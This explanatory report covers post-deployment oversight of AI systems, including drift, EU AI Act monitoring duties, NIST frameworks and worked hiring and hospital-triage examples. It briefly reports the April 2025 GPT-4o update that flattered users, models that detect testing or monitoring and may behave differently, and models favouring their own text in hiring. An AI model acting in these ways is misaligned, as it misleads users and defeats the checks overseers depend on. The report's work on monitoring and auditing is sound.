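# Overseeing AI systems after deployment through monitoring, audits and standards

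## What oversight after deployment is and why testing before release falls short

Oversight after deployment means checking an AI system once people are using it. It includes measuring how the system behaves, investigating failures, approving or refusing updates, and having someone independent examine the evidence. Organisations that build AI systems usually test them before release, but the results can become outdated as suppliers replace the underlying model, people use the system for new tasks, and those it assesses adapt to it. The European Union and some US states have passed laws that impose duties after deployment, though many of those duties do not apply yet.

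### One hiring tool over one year

In an imaginary case, a small software company sells a CV-screening tool to a retail chain with shops in Germany and Colorado, which starts ranking job applicants with it in January 2026. The tool reads CVs using a large language model (a program that learned to read and write from vast amounts of text) that the software company rents from another firm. Before the sale, the company ran four checks. Experienced recruiters worked with the tool and overruled its bad rankings. On a file of past applications, the tool's rankings matched the recruiters' own choices of whom to call. Changing the name or sex on a CV did not change its score. A lawyer listed the legal duties and their dates. All four checks came out well, but their results no longer hold by December.

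The users change first. In March the chain passes the tool from its recruitment office to shop managers, who have half an hour for forty applications and call the top five names without reading further. The tool ranks applicants exactly as before, but in the January trial a recruiter corrected its rankings, and the shop managers don't.

Testing before release can fall short because the inputs a system receives may change afterwards. In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a marketplace for freelance work, added a tool that writes cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied about five million cover letters from that year and found that workers wrote 16.8% of them with the tool. After the launch, the correlation between a letter's fit to the job post and the writer's chance of a callback fell by 52%. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from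 the same site and found that employers would pay well for workers with customised applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards. A screening tool that had already learned to reward well-fitted letters would go on rewarding them, even though its accuracy was measured on a kind of application that employers no longer receive.

In June the software company moves to a newer model. The fairness check covered the old one, so its results may not hold for the replacement, and rerunning it could miss a new problem. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several language models produce their own versions of 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI spread, then asked the models to judge. Most models preferred their own text to the human text, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations,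 applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. Employers now rent newer models, so the size of the effect may differ. Still, a change of model can change which applicants benefit, and a test that only alters names would not detect that.

The lawyer's January list went out of date over the summer. It gave 30 June 2026 as the start of Colorado's AI law and 2 August 2026 as the start of the EU's rules for hiring tools. Colorado's governor then signed a replacement law, as CBS News reported in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The law firm Proskauer called the new act significantly narrower and told employers to plan for 1 January 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the hiring rules to December 2027. It appeared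 in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old date. Both changes gave the chain more time, but a chain that kept to the January list would have prepared notices and records for rules that had since changed.

### Who does what

Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the software company is the provider because it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The retail chain is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. An organisation that builds a tool for its own staff has both roles. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the full legal definitions.

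An evaluation tests a system at one moment, on tasks the tester chooses. Providers run most evaluations before release, sometimes with outside testers. Post-deployment monitoring is any repeated measurement of a system once it is in at least partial real use. The provider and deployer share this work, since the provider knows the system's design and the deployer sees the users. EU law calls the provider's duty "post-market monitoring". An audit is a systematic, independent examination of evidence against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported finding. Auditors may come from inside or outside the organisation, as long as they did not build or run what they examine.

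Certification is narrower than an audit. An outside body confirms in writing that a system, or an organisation's way of managing its systems, meets set requirements. A standard is an agreed document that contains such requirements or a method for measuring something. Expert committees write standards at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the European committees CEN and CENELEC. Some European standards carry legal weight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law presumes a system meets the matching requirements if it follows a harmonised standard.

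### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct answers, or in the system's behaviour. In input drift, the system receives different material, but the right answer for any given item stays the same. Suppose the retail chain opens a shop near the Polish border and begins to receive CVs in Polish, when the January test file had almost none. The employer values a forklift licence as much as before, but nobody has tested whether the tool recognises one when the CV is in Polish.

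The relation between inputs and correct answers can change while the inputs look the same, which makes this kind of drift hard to notice. After Freelancer.com introduced a tool for writing cover letters, employers gave less weight to well-tailored letters, even from applicants who had not used it. Cui and colleagues saw this drop in the first month, and it was larger among employers who had hired recently. Employers relied more on workers' track records instead, and the correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score rose by 22%. The study did not measure whether the workers employers called were the ones who would have done the job well. GPT-4, which could also write cover letters, had come out a month before the site's tool, so both may have contributed to the drop.

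A system's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, but withdrew the new version because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said that its tests before release "generally looked good" and that the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. The company suspected that several changes to training had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery, and that users' approving clicks had made the problem worse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had by then had five major updates.

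Each kind of drift needs a different check. A provider can detect a change in behaviour by rerunning its old tests, but only if they measure that behaviour. OpenAI's tests did not catch the flattery. Old tests also cannot detect the Polish CVs or the devalued cover letters, because the test file still contains the old inputs and answers. To detect these, the provider needs new examples from real use, and for the cover letters it also needs new judgements about which applicants were good.

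### How much better tests could fix

The software company could have avoided some of the hiring tool's problems by testing the new model on AI-written CVs before switching. Xu and colleagues tested two remedies, telling models to ignore who wrote the CV and taking a vote among several models, and these cut the models' preference for their own text over human text by 17% to 63%. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. It also reports that tests of a model on its own don't accurately measure its safety once it works as an agent, meaning inside a program that lets it take many steps and use other software. The paper recommends testing every set-up that developers and deployers plan to use, which supports better testing before release at least as much as monitoring after it.

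Even a very good test has other limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and performance in the real world. It cites error-prone models that scored about as well as more reliable ones on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). It also cites medical work in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers among more than 300,000 real interactions. That figure is the total number of interactions, not the number of failures. Many AI systems can also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so one run of a test is only a sample. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently elsewhere. A test also can't include material written after it was run, so a test in January would miss letters that applicants wrote in May.

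Tests before release remain useful afterward because they provide a baseline for monitoring. Without one, a provider cannot tell whether a 10% error rate in August is worse than the rate at release.

### What practitioners told NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published the broadest recent survey of monitoring practice, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The survey draws on three workshops that the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025: one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts, and the largest for members of the NIST AI Consortium. It also draws on a literature review that grew from 23 papers to 87. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team grouped the material into six categories of monitoring.

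| Category | Plain question | Difficulties that attendees or researchers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still do its job? | Reliable correct answers to compare with are scarce or late; drift is hard to detect |
| Operational | Does the service keep running steadily? | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Do people understand it and get good results from it? | Little research on how users and systems change each other; users ignore surveys |
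| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | A system may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it meet the rules that apply to it? | Rules differ by place and keep changing; few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to people and society at large? | Few measures of benefit; incident logs miss harm that is spread thinly over thousands of people |

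Several problems affect all six, including poor communication between organisations. A developer often does not know how customers use its model unless a deployer reports back, and the deployer cannot see inside the model. Activity logs may contain personal data that the law forbids companies to share, and promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. In the hiring example, the software company may never learn that shop managers have taken over, and the chain may never learn about the new model. Incident databases use different criteria, and attendees were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

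Fragmented logs make it hard to reconstruct a failure. A single answer may pass through several services, each with its own records. With agents, delays between machines also make it impossible to capture the state of every part of the system at one instant.

Incentives are weak too. Attendees told NIST that customers see little reason to pay extra for monitoring, that nobody gains by reporting an incident, and that competition rewards speed. They also mentioned cost and a shortage of staff who can judge what to monitor. Much of this stems from a lack of trusted guidance. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one attendee remarked, and another asked how monitoring differed from an audit.

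Rao and colleagues record these views but do not test any monitoring method, so their work does not show which technique would have caught the cover-letter problem, or at what cost. They cover papers only up to June 2025, which is old for research on agents. They note that workshop attendees discussed human factors more than the literature does, and suggest that the topic may be underexplored. That is plausible, but the difference could also come from who attended.

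### The EU's high-risk categories and dates

The AI Act's main duties, including post-market monitoring, apply to high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk by two routes. The first is Annex III, which lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entry, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers software that filters job applications, which includes the hiring tool. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. The second route is Annex I, which lists product-safety laws. AI is high-risk under this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside assessment. *High-risk AI systems*,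 from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives toys, radio equipment and medical devices as examples of covered products. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Union set these dates in the July 2026 regulation because standards and national authorities were late, and it also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime into sector law. A high-risk system already on the market before its date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

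### The oversight cycle

Work on a deployed system follows a repeating cycle, whatever dates the law sets. The provider states its claims about the system and the users, inputs, model version and legal setting they apply to. The provider and deployer monitor whether each claim still holds. When one fails, they correct the system, restrict its use or withdraw it, and they notify the authorities where the law requires it. An auditor who took no part in these steps examines the evidence. The provider then revises the claims, and monitoring starts again from the new ones.

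A modest, usable first claim for the hiring tool would be that trained recruiters who use this version of the model and read every application produce shortlists as good as their unaided ones, on applications from the past six months. Anyone who compares this claim with the shop managers' routine in March can see that it no longer covers how the chain uses the tool, long before anyone has measured a drop in the quality of its hires.

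## Stating what trustworthy means for one system in one setting

Most requirements are much vaguer than the first claim for the hiring tool. A buyer asks for a "reliable" system, or a law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and somebody has to turn the word into a statement that evidence could contradict. The main international frameworks list properties to consider and all require organisations to keep checking them, but they leave most of the choices about measures and numbers to the people who apply them.

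### How the frameworks define trustworthiness

The shortest definition comes from *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022), a vocabulary for information technology in general. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to a note to the definition, the characteristics that need checking depend on the sector, product, data and technology. Another note lists fifteen examples, including accuracy, privacy, safety and usability. The list is open, but it does not include fairness. Verifiability includes measurement and objective evidence, so a system that works well would not meet the definition unless someone could show that it does.

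Time enters the definition of trustworthiness through individual characteristics such as reliability. A reliable system can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The interval may be in calendar time, operating cycles or distance, and the unit should always be clear. A provider's claim that a system is reliable is incomplete without the interval and the conditions.

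The US framework borrows several of these definitions and adds more advice on using them. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is a chapter of the agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF 1.0. It lists seven characteristics. In plainer words, a trustworthy system:

- gives valid results for its intended use, and gives them reliably
- does not endanger people, property or the environment
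- resists attacks and recovers from unexpected events
- comes with enough information for people to judge it, and with someone who answers for it
- lets people understand how it reached a result and what the result means
- protects privacy
- treats people fairly, with harmful bias kept in check

Validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, and NIST expects organisations to assess both in deployed systems through continued testing or monitoring. NIST warns in the summary of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) that data can change over time in ways that affect trustworthiness and are hard to understand.

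NIST also warns that the characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, for instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which may affect its fairness. Organisations can identify and measure such a trade-off, but how they resolve it depends on the values at stake. NIST asks them to make that choice openly and justify it. It leaves the measures and exact thresholds to human judgement, and notes that a system's designer may see the characteristics differently from its deployer.

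The US framework is changing. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's current name for its AI work generally, as on its *Super intelligence* topic page. A contract that refers to "the NIST characteristics" should name the version, because a later list may differ.

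An expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) traces how they move from a general idea towards practice. Trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life. Four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) lead to seven requirements: people should stay in control of the system; it should be technically sound and safe; its makers should protect privacy and manage data properly; it should be open to scrutiny; it should treat people without discrimination; it should benefit society and the environment; and someone should answer for its effects. A voluntary self-assessment list accompanies the requirements. The guidelines are not law, but the AI Act's recitals refer to them, and its requirements for high-risk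 systems make many of the same ideas binding.

Article 9 of the Act treats risk management as a continuous, iterative process over the whole life of a high-risk system. The provider must identify and evaluate risks, address them, and regularly review this work using findings from post-market monitoring. The Act does not supply thresholds for testing. The provider must define metrics and thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them.

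The principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, are less detailed and not binding. Governments adopted them in 2019 and updated them in 2024. Under the principles, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life, including under foreseeable misuse, and the people and organisations responsible for them should manage risks continually.

### What the frameworks leave open

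All five texts allow for context, and all but the ISO/IEC vocabulary explicitly call for attention throughout a system's life. The vocabulary implies this through definitions such as the one for reliability. However, their lists differ. Societal and environmental well-being is a separate item in the European guidelines but not among NIST's seven characteristics. A provider could therefore follow one framework carefully and still not consider something that another includes.

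None of them specifies how many missed patients are too many for a hospital, or how much worse a shortlist can get before a shop should stop using the hiring tool. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, point out that governance frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, typically don't prescribe one set of working measures across different types of AI.

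Some of this is unavoidable, since a single threshold could hardly suit both a film recommender and a cancer test. Some properties are also easier to measure than others. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 183 publications and found that robustness and similar technical requirements can often be assessed with established tests, while human-centred ones also need ethical, legal and cultural judgement. It lists dependence on context and change in evolving systems among the open research problems. A provider will therefore usually find a claim about accuracy easier to write than one about human oversight, and may be tempted to write only the claim about accuracy.

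### Turning a word into a checkable claim

A useful first step is to ask who relies on the system, for what, and which failure would hurt someone. The answer suggests a property, and five more entries turn it into a claim. The table shows these entries for an imaginary triage model that flags possible serious infections in patients arriving at Hospital A's emergency department.

| Part of the claim | Question to answer | Entry for the triage model |
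|---|---|---|
| Property | What should the system do well, and for whom? | Give nurses valid alerts about serious infection |
| Population | Which cases does the claim cover? | Adults arriving at Hospital A's emergency department |
| Measure | What will someone count, and against what truth? | Share of ill patients flagged, and share of alerts that are correct, both judged by a doctor's diagnosis within 48 hours |
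| Threshold | How good is good enough? | At least 75% of ill patients flagged; at least one alert in three correct |
| Conditions | What has to stay the same? | Same model version and alert setting; a nurse reviews every alert; at least 6% of arrivals are ill |
| Lapse | When does the claim stop counting? | After six months, or at once if the model, the alert setting or the department changes |

The population needs to be defined carefully because an average can hide poor performance in one group. A model that flags 80 of 100 ill patients might flag 70 of the 80 younger patients but only 10 of the 20 who are over eighty. NIST suggests that accuracy results may be broken down for different segments of the data. In this example, a separate threshold for older patients would reveal the problem.

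The measure has to specify where the correct answer comes from. Two teams can report the share of ill patients flagged and get different results because one uses a doctor's diagnosis to decide who was ill and the other uses a billing code. The measure also needs a time limit, since an alert that comes after the doctor has started treatment is of little use to the nurse.

The hospital should set the threshold before anyone sees the results, based on what it can tolerate. The threshold also has to allow for chance. If only 20 ill patients arrive during the check and the model flags 16, it has caught 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The claim should therefore specify whether the threshold applies to the observed figure or to the lower end of that range. Raza and colleagues require such a range with every score in their framework.

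Conditions cover every assumption behind the test, including assumptions about what people do. Ferrario's checklist for auditors has entries for the target population, uses the provider excludes, assumptions about human oversight, known limitations, and a period of validity with triggers for a new check. A lapsed claim may still be true, but nobody should rely on it until someone has repeated the measurement.

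The hiring tool's first claim doesn't yet meet this standard because it promises shortlists "as good as" the recruiters' unaided ones without defining "good." The chain could have managers interview applicants from both kinds of shortlist, without telling them which kind each applicant came from, and compare the share they would hire. It could then require the share from the aided shortlists to be, say, no more than five percentage points below the share from the unaided ones. Any claim is still too vague if nobody can name a result that would prove it wrong.

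### One model in two hospitals

The triage table requires at least 6% of arrivals to be ill. This condition concerns the patients rather than the model, but how often an alert is right depends on how many patients are ill.

Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of patients who are ill, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it leaves 90% of the others unflagged. At Hospital A, 10% of arrivals have a serious infection. At Hospital B, 2% do. For every 1,000 arrivals:

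| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of the ill) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the infection | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of these) | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |

In general, if *p* is the share of patients who are ill (the prevalence):

share of alerts correct = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

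With this model's sensitivity and specificity, the share of alerts that are correct falls to one in three when *p* is just under 6%, hence the condition in the table. A provider who advertised "80% sensitivity and 90% specificity" would be right about both hospitals, but the nurses at B would find that six out of seven alerts were false and might reasonably start to ignore them.

The calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, which may overstate the model's performance at Hospital B. Infections there may be milder or at an earlier stage, which makes them harder to detect, so the model could catch fewer than 80% of them. Even at Hospital A, a larger share of alerts will be false if serious infections become rarer in summer, even if the software stays the same.

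### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known case from 2021 shows how much can depend on the measure and the setting. Epic Systems sells software for patient records, and hundreds of US hospitals had adopted its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan Medical School tested the tool on their own hospital's existing records and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), the retrospective study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

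Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. It nevertheless raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients. MedCity News (2021) quoted Wong as saying it "only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice". In the published paper, sepsis occurred in about 7% of hospital stays and about 12% of alerts were correct.

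The study's best-known figure, 63%, measures how well the model ranks hospital stays by sepsis risk. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model gives the sepsis case the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. MedCity News incorrectly described the figure as the share of patients the model classified correctly. Wong and colleagues called the model's performance "substantially worse" than Epic had reported.

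Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Both sides could have calculated correctly and still reached different results. A hospital comparing the two results needed to know which definition each side had used, and which one matched the moment when its doctors would want an alert.

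The study covered one university's patients, so it does not show how accurate the model is at other hospitals. Its 2021 figures also describe an old version of the model. In 2022 Epic overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. A hospital that runs the new version needs its own results.

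### Can providers just pick easy criteria?

If trustworthiness depends on context, a provider can choose a context in which its system looks good. The triage company could advertise its 90% specificity and leave out the share of alerts that are correct, or test the model only at Hospital A. Ferrario worries that vague requirements under the AI Act may encourage companies to exploit the ambiguity and avoid costly reassessment. In one of the paper's examples, a vendor charges airports more for a faster face-recognition system, citing its own "system operational adequacy" index, although the extra speed makes no difference to passengers standing in a queue anyway.

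Ferrario proposes letting measures and weights vary, but requiring providers to declare and justify them in a standard, comparable form. Raza and colleagues have a similar rule for anyone who combines several results into one score. They set no default weights, and the evaluator must declare the weights before scoring, record them with the evidence and justify them for the intended use.

Declaring weights in advance prevents a provider from choosing them afterwards to raise its system's score. Suppose a system gets 4 out of 4 for capability and 1 out of 4 for safety. Its average is 2.5 with equal weights, but 3.4 if capability counts for 80%. If the provider has to choose and explain the weights beforehand, a buyer can at least ask why safety counts for so little, and an auditor can notice if the weights change the next year.

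The two papers differ on how much to rely on a combined score. Ferrario favours an overall trustworthiness level, because reacting to every small dip in one measure would cause needless alarms, and a temporary decline may be tolerable while other measures stay high. Raza and colleagues report eight separate dimensions by default and let some failures override the averages. In their test, for instance, an AI agent's safety score is zero if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe, however well it does otherwise. NIST's framework is closer to Raza and colleagues' approach, because it describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics.

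Separate thresholds seem better than a combined score wherever a failure could seriously hurt someone. A hospital should not accept more missed infections just because the triage model has become faster. A combined score may still help a provider decide when several small declines together deserve a closer look.

An openly declared choice can still be a bad one, and reasonable criteria sometimes conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a warehouse job that requires a forklift licence, which 50 of the men and 30 of the women have. A tool that shortlists exactly the licence holders treats every qualified applicant alike, but it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. To make those rates equal, it would have to reject qualified men or accept women without a licence. The employer can declare either definition of fairness and give reasons for it, but the form cannot determine which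 is right. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, call the choice between incompatible definitions a fundamentally political question. They think an audit can help people reach an imperfect but publicly defensible answer.

So the reply deals well with hidden or shifting criteria, but less well with criteria that are openly stated but too easy to meet. For those, someone other than the provider must be able to reject the justification. There is also little evidence for the reply so far. Ferrario offers a conceptual argument, not a tested procedure, and Raza and colleagues say that testing their framework in real deployments is an essential next step.

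A buyer can set its own criteria without waiting for a standard form. The retail chain could write its own population, measures and thresholds into the contract before the software company shows it any results. The software company might refuse some of them or ask for a higher price, but it could no longer choose the criteria alone.

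## Writing the monitoring plan

Once Hospital A and its supplier have agreed on a claim about the triage model, someone has to keep checking that it holds. A monitoring plan sets out who measures what, on which cases and how often, and what they do when a result is bad. EU law will require such a plan for high-risk systems, but the provider will decide nearly all of its contents.

### What Article 72 requires

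*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up and document a monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must actively collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, whether from deployers or other sources. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include human oversight as well as accuracy, so the triage supplier would need to know whether nurses still review the alerts. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, for example if the hospital buys a second tool that orders blood tests whenever the triage model raises an alert.

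The duty does not cover the "sensitive operational data" of police forces and other law-enforcement deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the recent changes marked, defines this as data on preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime, where disclosing the data could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A company that sells face recognition to the police must still monitor it, perhaps with error logs or tests on other images. But the company could lack the data it needs most, because whether the software picked the right person may be recorded only in the case file.

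The plan is part of the Annex IV technical documentation, which a provider draws up before release to show that a system complies, so the provider has to write it before there is any real use to monitor. If a product-safety law already requires a monitoring plan, as EU law on medical devices does, the provider may add the AI Act's elements to that plan as long as the protection is equivalent. Ferrario noted that providers had little guidance beyond the plan's scope and some general governance recommendations.

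### From a binding template to guidance

The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt binding rules by 2 February 2026, with a template and a list of elements for every plan. The European Union dropped this requirement in its July 2026 regulation. The Commission must now publish guidance with an optional template by 2 September 2027. According to the regulation's recitals, this lets providers fit the monitoring to their own organisation.

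Providers lose some certainty in exchange, because a company that had filled in every part of a binding template could have shown an inspector that nothing was missing. The guidance is also due only three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin, which is late for a provider that still has to negotiate access to its customers' data.

### Whether Article 72 already applies

The July regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, concludes that providers of AI in products under Section A of Annex I have had monitoring duties since then. The text gives this some support, because the 2024 version delayed the classification of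 these products together with the "corresponding obligations", while the new version names only parts of Chapter III.

Even so, Article 72 doesn't cover any systems yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines those systems, is in one of the postponed sections. So are the requirements that the provider is supposed to check and the duty to keep technical documentation. The exemption in Article 111(2) for systems already on the market supports this reading, since it covers every high-risk system on sale today. In practice, Article 72 therefore takes effect with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028. A court could read the text differently, but it would have to explain how a provider can monitor compliance with requirements that don't apply.

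The exemption would also cover the hiring tool, but it ends when a system's design changes significantly. A company that replaces its language model every few months may not keep the exemption for long.

### What goes into the plan

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Annex IV into questions for providers of hiring tools. It asks them to justify the plan's metrics, frequency and human involvement, and to explain how the plan detects drift and how deployers' feedback gets into it. For medical software, Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, add subgroups, minimum sample sizes and a route from each signal to an action. They describe their templates as conceptual, and nobody has yet tested them in practice. A plan for the triage model might look like this:

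| Item | Entry for the triage model | How a bad choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Inputs, score, alert, model version, alert setting, nurse's decision, times | Nobody can tell which version missed a patient |
| Correct answers | Doctor's diagnosis within 48 hours, for all patients with alerts and a random sample of the others | The model appears to miss almost nobody |
| Subgroups | Patients over eighty; night arrivals; each make of bedside monitor | Complaints come from one group while the average stays flat |
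| Data holder | Hospital keeps patient records and sends the supplier monthly counts | The supplier hears of a failure months later |
| Thresholds | Under 75% of ill patients flagged, or under one alert in three correct | Alarms go off every week, or never |
| Frequency | Alert counts weekly; accuracy every six months; both after an update | Results arrive too late to help, or jump about at random |
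| Owner | A named emergency doctor, with a deputy | Alarms pile up unread |
| Action | Review missed cases within a week; screen patients without the model until someone finds the cause | The same alarm returns and nothing changes |

### Logs and correct answers

*Policy Cards* (2025), which proposes a machine-readable format for rules on AI agents, includes a sample plan for a hospital triage agent. The agent logs each decision with its confidence score, the number of missing vital signs, the patient's age and the model version, among other fields, and keeps the record for 365 days. An investigator can use the model version to tell whether errors began with an update, and the hospital can use the patient's age to check the results for older patients separately.

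Every extra field takes up storage and may add personal data that the hospital has to protect, but a field that nobody recorded usually can't be recovered. The retention period should be longer than the time it takes to learn the correct answer. If the retail chain wants to know whether the people it hired were still there after a year, it can't delete the logs after six months.

Getting correct answers to compare with a model's outputs is often the hardest part of the plan. They arrive within two days for the triage model but take months for the hiring tool. For rejected applicants they never arrive, because nobody sees how those people would have done the job. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry writing, counts 15 sources that report missing correct answers as a problem and only eight that address it.

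The random sample of patients without alerts is meant to find those the model missed, who went home or waited. Checking only patients with alerts would be easier, since a doctor will examine them anyway, but it would show how many alerts were false and almost nothing about missed patients. The chain could do something similar by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants whom the tool ranked low.

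Teams can watch indirect signals while they wait for correct answers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists several for a clinical setting, including alert rates, clusters of cases in which clinicians overrode the system, near misses and the time staff take to process the system's output. These signals are quick and easy to collect but ambiguous. If nurses override fewer alerts, the model may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped reading them. A plan that relies on overrides should also include an occasional check against real diagnoses.

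### Subgroups and who holds the data

The plan should name its subgroups in advance, because someone who searches through dozens of groups afterwards will usually find one that looks bad by chance. Ardic and Dinc recommend grouping by technical factors, such as scanner make or image quality, as well as by demographics. If a hospital replaces its scanners, the model could get worse for every patient scanned on the new machines, and a breakdown by age and sex would not show this.

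Some fairness checks need data that the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, treats as especially sensitive, which includes ethnicity and health but not sex or age. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring in hiring, found that the AI Act's permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias, as it stood in February, did not cover checks on a live system's output. Providers therefore had to find a legal basis in the GDPR alone. The July amendment widened the permission. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the new Article 4a covers providers and deployers of AI systems generally, but only where the processing is strictly necessary and with safeguards. Since deployers use a system only after release, the new permission probably covers live monitoring too.

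The provider has the legal duty to monitor, but the deployer usually has the evidence, such as records of whom the retail chain hired. Once the high-risk rules start, Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to monitor the system's operation as the provider's instructions describe, inform the provider where relevant, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the instructions don't mention overrides, the chain has little reason to count them.

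The deployer and provider can divide the data in three main ways. The deployer can send full records, which lets the provider investigate individual failures but exposes the most personal information. It can send counts, such as applications, shortlists and hires by group each month, which are safer but don't show why a number changed. *Co-designing for Compliance* covers the third option, multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. This technique suits a provider that wants one fairness figure across many employers, though it takes more engineering than a monthly spreadsheet. For most deployers, counts are a sensible default, with a contract that gives the provider access to selected records after an alarm.

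### Thresholds, frequency, owners and actions

Ardic and Dinc give example thresholds for software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. Suppose 75% to 85% of its positive results were correct before release. If the share falls below 72% over at least 50 consecutive cases, or in two review periods, the hospital investigates. If it falls below 70% and the change is statistically significant, the hospital may have the software recalibrated or retrained within limits agreed in advance.

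Two levels are sensible because an investigation costs much less than retraining. But 50 cases is a small sample: if the true share were still 80%, about 6% of batches of 50 positive results would fall below 72% by chance. A hospital that checked one batch a month would have roughly an even chance of a needless investigation within a year. It may accept that for a tool that sends people to invasive procedures, but probably not for one that sorts appointment letters. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends writing down how many false alarms and missed failures the organisation will tolerate, and resetting thresholds on a schedule and after major changes.

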